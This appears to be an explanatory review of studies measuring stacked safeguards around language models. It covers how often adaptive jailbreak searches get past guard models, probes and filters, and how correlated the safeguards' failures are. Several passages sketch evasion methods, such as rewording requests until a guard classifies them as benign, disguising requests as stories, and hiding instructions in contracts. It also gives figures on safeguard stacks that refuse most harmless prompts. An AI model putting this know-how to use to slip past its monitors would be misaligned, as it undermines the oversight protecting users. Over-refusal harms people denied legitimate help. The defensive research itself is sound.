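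The table of detection rates may therefore overstate the harm, because it counts every text that evaded the guards, whether or not the protected model then gave a harmful answer. In another test in the same paper, the model gave no harmful answers to 50 prompts from the unadapted version of this attack, even with no guard.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of a comparable constraint, which required their simulated pedestrians to keep looking like pedestrians. Joint success was 64% with the constraint and 80% without it, so the constraint hindered the attacker but was far from a reliable defence.

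## What measurements of stacked language model safeguards show

Designers of layered defences often estimate a stack's strength by multiplying its layers' miss rates. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, assumes that four of its layers miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of a certain kind of attack, and multiplies these rates to get a combined miss rate of 0.045%. This is correct only if the layers fail independently. If they all tended to miss the same attacks, the combined rate could be as high as the best layer's 5%, over 100 times the estimate.

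Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) tested this assumption on a working stack. Other researchers have since measured different kinds of stack, and some of their results are more encouraging.

### Seven safeguards around two open models

The main experiment protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. A second round used Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more readily. The attacker tried to make the model comply with 100 harmful requests, called behaviours, from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The benchmark also supplies 100 matching benign prompts.

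Five of the seven safeguards are guards that can block a prompt:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that the protected model finds improbable, such as a string of gibberish.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for odd-looking text without using any model.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies both the prompt and the answer.
- Two probes read the protected model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.

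The other two change what the protected model receives. A priming prompt adds instructions that make refusal more likely. A perturbation aggregator scrambles some characters in four copies of the prompt, has the model answer each copy, and returns an answer of the majority type, either refusal or compliance.

The assembled stack follows the block-on-any rule. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the anomaly statistic and the probes to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions.

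Both attacks were automated searches that took account of the safeguard they faced. One recombined a fixed set of framing sentences around the request, and the other had a language model read the replies and rewrite the prompt. The sentence search tried a median of 720 candidates per behaviour, and the rewriting attack tried only 24. Each attack ran three times with different random seeds. The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer, and the share of the 100 benign prompts that went unanswered:

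| Safeguard used alone | Sentence search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

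### Three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together

Attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which behaviours get through does not show whether a single prompt would get past them all, because an adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard. A prompt must be fluent to get past the likelihood filter, for example, but fluency does not help it get past the guard model. Two safeguards could therefore let through the same behaviours even though each would catch the prompts that got past the other.

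Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured three quantities:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is how far two safeguards let through the same behaviours when the attacker targets each one separately.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is how far they fail on the same prompts. The formula for joint misses requires this quantity.
- *The assembled-stack residual* is the share of behaviours that get through when the attacker targets the whole stack.

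None of these determines the others. A developer ultimately needs the third, but the first is the easiest to obtain from separate evaluations.

#### Behaviours that get past two safeguards

Even with no safeguard, two runs of the sentence search tend to succeed on the same behaviours, because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. The correlation between these runs averaged 0.62, with individual estimates from 0.56 to 0.66. A correlation between two safeguards suggests a shared weakness only if it exceeds this level.

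Correlations among the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and no pair was clearly above the baseline of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded it, but by at most 0.026, while the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The rewriting attack gave the same result around a lower baseline of 0.30.

Differences in difficulty between behaviours explained much of the association. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each behaviour got through with no safeguard, the average correlation among these 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty's estimated contribution was 83% in a statistical model where it was the only thing the safeguards shared.

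The correlation near 0.62 is weak evidence about whether two effective safeguards would fail together. Five of the six safeguards in these pairs left the sentence search about as successful as it was with no safeguard. Attacking two of them separately was therefore almost the same as attacking the bare model twice, which we would expect to produce a similar correlation.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. The guard model let through about three behaviours in 100, too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so these low values don't show that its errors were independent.

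#### Prompts that get past two safeguards

For the second quantity, the researchers ran all 800 final prompts from the eight searches (one per safeguard and one without any) through every safeguard. Four of the seven safeguards had almost no effect: the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked no prompts, the anomaly statistic blocked 7, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The guard model blocked 786.

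The filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.0 on these prompts. Each also had a correlation of 1.0 with the unprotected model, so their correlation with each other doesn't by itself show that they share a blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the unprotected model on the same prompts to identify safeguards that do nothing.

The comparison is also useful when a guard blocks many prompts. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), yet the results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so judging the probe by its block rate would have greatly exaggerated its value.

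### What got through the assembled stack

The researchers then ran the sentence search against the full stack, a version without the guard model, and four pairs. For comparison, they predicted each result by counting the behaviours that had got past every member in the separate tests:

| Stack on Vicuna | Measured | Predicted from separate tests | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
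| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

Every stack except the full one let through more than predicted from the separate tests. Too little got through the full stack for a useful comparison. None of the pairs did better than its best member. The six-member stack improved on its best member by about 7 percentage points, less than half the predicted improvement.

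Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards. Chance could explain most of it, though. The prediction counts a behaviour only if several separate attacks all succeeded, and the search sometimes fails even when nothing stands in its way. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two attacks on the *unprotected* model would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 66.7%

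of behaviours. Treating those two runs as tests of two safeguards would give a prediction of 67%, although the attack really succeeds 74% of the time. That gap of 7 points is about the same as the gaps for the four pairs. Six such runs would all succeed on only about 56% of behaviours, if the chances of success follow a beta distribution.

Counting behaviours that survive several separate attacks is therefore a biased way to predict a stack's strength, even if its safeguards do not interact. The measured 57% is the right figure for this stack and attack, but the 10-point gap is not good evidence that the safeguards weakened one another.

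#### Refusals that no safeguard causes alone

Interactions are much clearer for benign prompts, which involve no random search. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the matched benign prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard refused alone. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the figures were 90% and 99.5%.

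Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which both affect how the model answers. A model instructed to be careful may find a scrambled question suspicious when it would normally answer it.

The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of benign prompts. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled refusals of benign prompts but reduced the attacks let through only to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

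### Why the guard model's result changed

The guard model stopped nearly all the prompts from the sentence search but admitted 19% of the rewriting attack's attempts. The rewriting attack tried a thirtieth as many candidates, so a larger budget cannot explain the difference. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard flagged the recombined framing sentences as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack used a language model to reword the actual request until the guard classified it as benign.

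They point out that 81% of attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so on these figures the guard added very little. The comparison may somewhat understate the guard's effect, because attacks on a safeguard started with prompts produced by the search against the bare model.

The priming prompt, by contrast, made no difference to the sentence search but cut the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%, the best result of any safeguard. A developer who tested only with the sentence search would have kept the guard model and discarded the priming prompt. The likelihood filter's performance depended even more on the attack. It blocked every prompt containing one known string of optimised text and none of the fluent prompts from the sentence search.

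### Why a 1% setting became 26%

The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to produce a false-block rate of 1%. The actual rate was about 1% on general instructions, but 26% on JailbreakBench's benign prompts and 15% on OR-Bench's. These benign prompts resemble harmful ones, so a probe that responds partly to subject matter will give them higher scores.

To test for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well each probe could distinguish between two collections of harmless prompts. A pure harm detector should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The middle-layer probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.93 for separating harmful from benign prompts. The early-layer probe scored 0.87 on the two harmless collections and 0.64 on detecting harm, so it was largely a topic detector.

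The middle-layer probe also shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can fail against attacks. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts that the sentence search had adapted to it. The highest score among those prompts was well below the threshold.

### How far the study reaches

Both protected models are small and date from 2023. The study covers only single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message instead of building up to a request over a conversation. All the harmful behaviours come from one benchmark. Each attack family was one fixed search, whereas a real attacker can switch methods.

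Grading added noise to the measurements. An automated grader gave the same answer a different verdict in 4.7% of repeated judgements. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, which a second grader resolved. One of the researchers labelled 618 mostly difficult cases without seeing the automated verdicts and called 494 of them harmful, while the automated graders called 402 harmful. Using the human labels lowered the baseline correlation only from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair without the guard model exceeded this lower baseline. Errors of this size cannot explain the guard model's drop from 74% to 3%, but they could affect comparisons among the weaker safeguards.

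A more basic problem is that the method works best on weak safeguards. On unprotected Llama-2, the sentence search succeeded on only 15% of behaviours, and the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 depending on which runs the researchers compared. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every benign prompt. Llama-2 alone already refused half of the matched benign prompts. Before running such a study, a tester can check that the attack sometimes succeeds on the unprotected model and that the model answers most benign prompts.

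### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

Two detectors that work in very different ways can be nearly independent, at least when nobody is trying to fool both. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five layers of checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written text patterns. The other four were language model judges (GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude). Of the 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked.

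| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the members' separate miss rates. For the two Claude judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would. The rules and Opus come to about 2.1. Judges from different companies did no better than judges from the same one. GPT-5.5 paired with a DeepSeek model was worth 1.26 layers when requests for human review counted as misses.

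Independence alone doesn't make a layer useful. The rules covered a set of cloud computing and infrastructure actions poorly, missing 53% of the dangerous ones. Adding cloud rules cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the rule-judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

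No attacker adapted to these checks, which matters especially for the rules because someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The near-independence could disappear under attack, so the study doesn't contradict Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose attacker made most of the safeguards irrelevant. In both studies, difficulty accounted for a substantial part of the overlap between learned detectors, but neither study could establish what causes the rest.

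Yang also found that small choices in the test could change the result:

- GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses.
- A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of tests and 76 in another, where the instructions and the way of delivering the cases differed.
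- The service answered 50 of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, so a tester has to log which model actually replied.

### Stacks that face a fixed set of attacks

Stacks look much better when the attacks are chosen without regard to the defence. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks against unprotected models, picked five strong ones, and used them to test combinations of 15 defences. All the combinations of guards used the block-on-any rule.

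The input guard WildGuard alone reduced attack success by 80% on average. Adding the much smaller PromptGuard raised the reduction to 87%, a third guard raised it to 94%, and a fourth to 95%. If the guards had failed independently, two would have let through about 9% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and three about 3%, but they let through 13% and 6%. This comparison is only a rough check because it multiplies failure rates averaged over several attacks and models.

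The strongest recommended stack combined five guards with a change to the prompt. It stopped every attack that succeeded without it on GPT-5.4-mini and reduced attack success by 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also rejected about 8% of 250 benign prompts written to look risky, while the unprotected models rejected none. WildGuard and PromptGuard alone rejected 1.2% and reduced attack success by 90% and 85%. A large stack can therefore avoid the near-total refusal that Alotaibi and Ahmed saw, although the different prompts and safeguards rule out a direct comparison.

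The attack figures measure protection against known methods, not against an attacker who studies the defence first. Luo and Han also warn that choosing the best defences for each stage separately may not produce the best pipeline, because changing the prompt can affect how an output guard behaves.

### Evidence from frontier systems

In pilot runs, Luo and Han found that attacks on the strongest commercial models almost never succeeded, which left too little signal to compare defences. Anthropic's paid testing avoids this problem by counting serious vulnerabilities.

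One of Anthropic's comparisons suggests that two guards can be worse than one. Cunningham and colleagues compared the older pair of input and output guards with the single exchange classifier, which had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the pair and 2 in 226,000 on the single guard, so the pair's rate was about twice as high. Chance could still explain the difference, because at the pair's rate testers would have found only about four vulnerabilities in the single guard.

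The same researchers checked whether a guard that works differently makes different errors. On attempts by paid testers, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This agrees with Yang's finding that different mechanisms help more than additional judges, and the prompts came from people trying to break such systems. However, the researchers compared scores on prompts that had already been collected, so nobody was adapting them to the probe and classifier together.

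Even extensive testing by paid outsiders can miss weaknesses. In the bounty programme for the earlier two-stage cascade, no single jailbreak got the system to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Google's measurements also show that the best guard depends on the attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the selected probe missed 2.4% of cyberattack requests that used existing jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a guard, missed 8.7%. When a language model had disguised the requests as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say that their methods, including combining the two guards, do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

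Stacking two models eliminated false positives in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in legal contracts to manipulate AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the contracts, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked only those Haiku flagged. This confirming cascade caught 90% of the attacks within its scope, as many as Haiku alone, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. Such cascades usually lose some detections, but this one did not, evidently because Opus confirmed Haiku's correct flags.

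Combining guards can also introduce software faults. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for the stored memories of AI agents. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one of them could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question until they fixed it. That fault caused a visible crash, but Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs in their system created working jailbreaks. Testing each guard separately would not find such faults.
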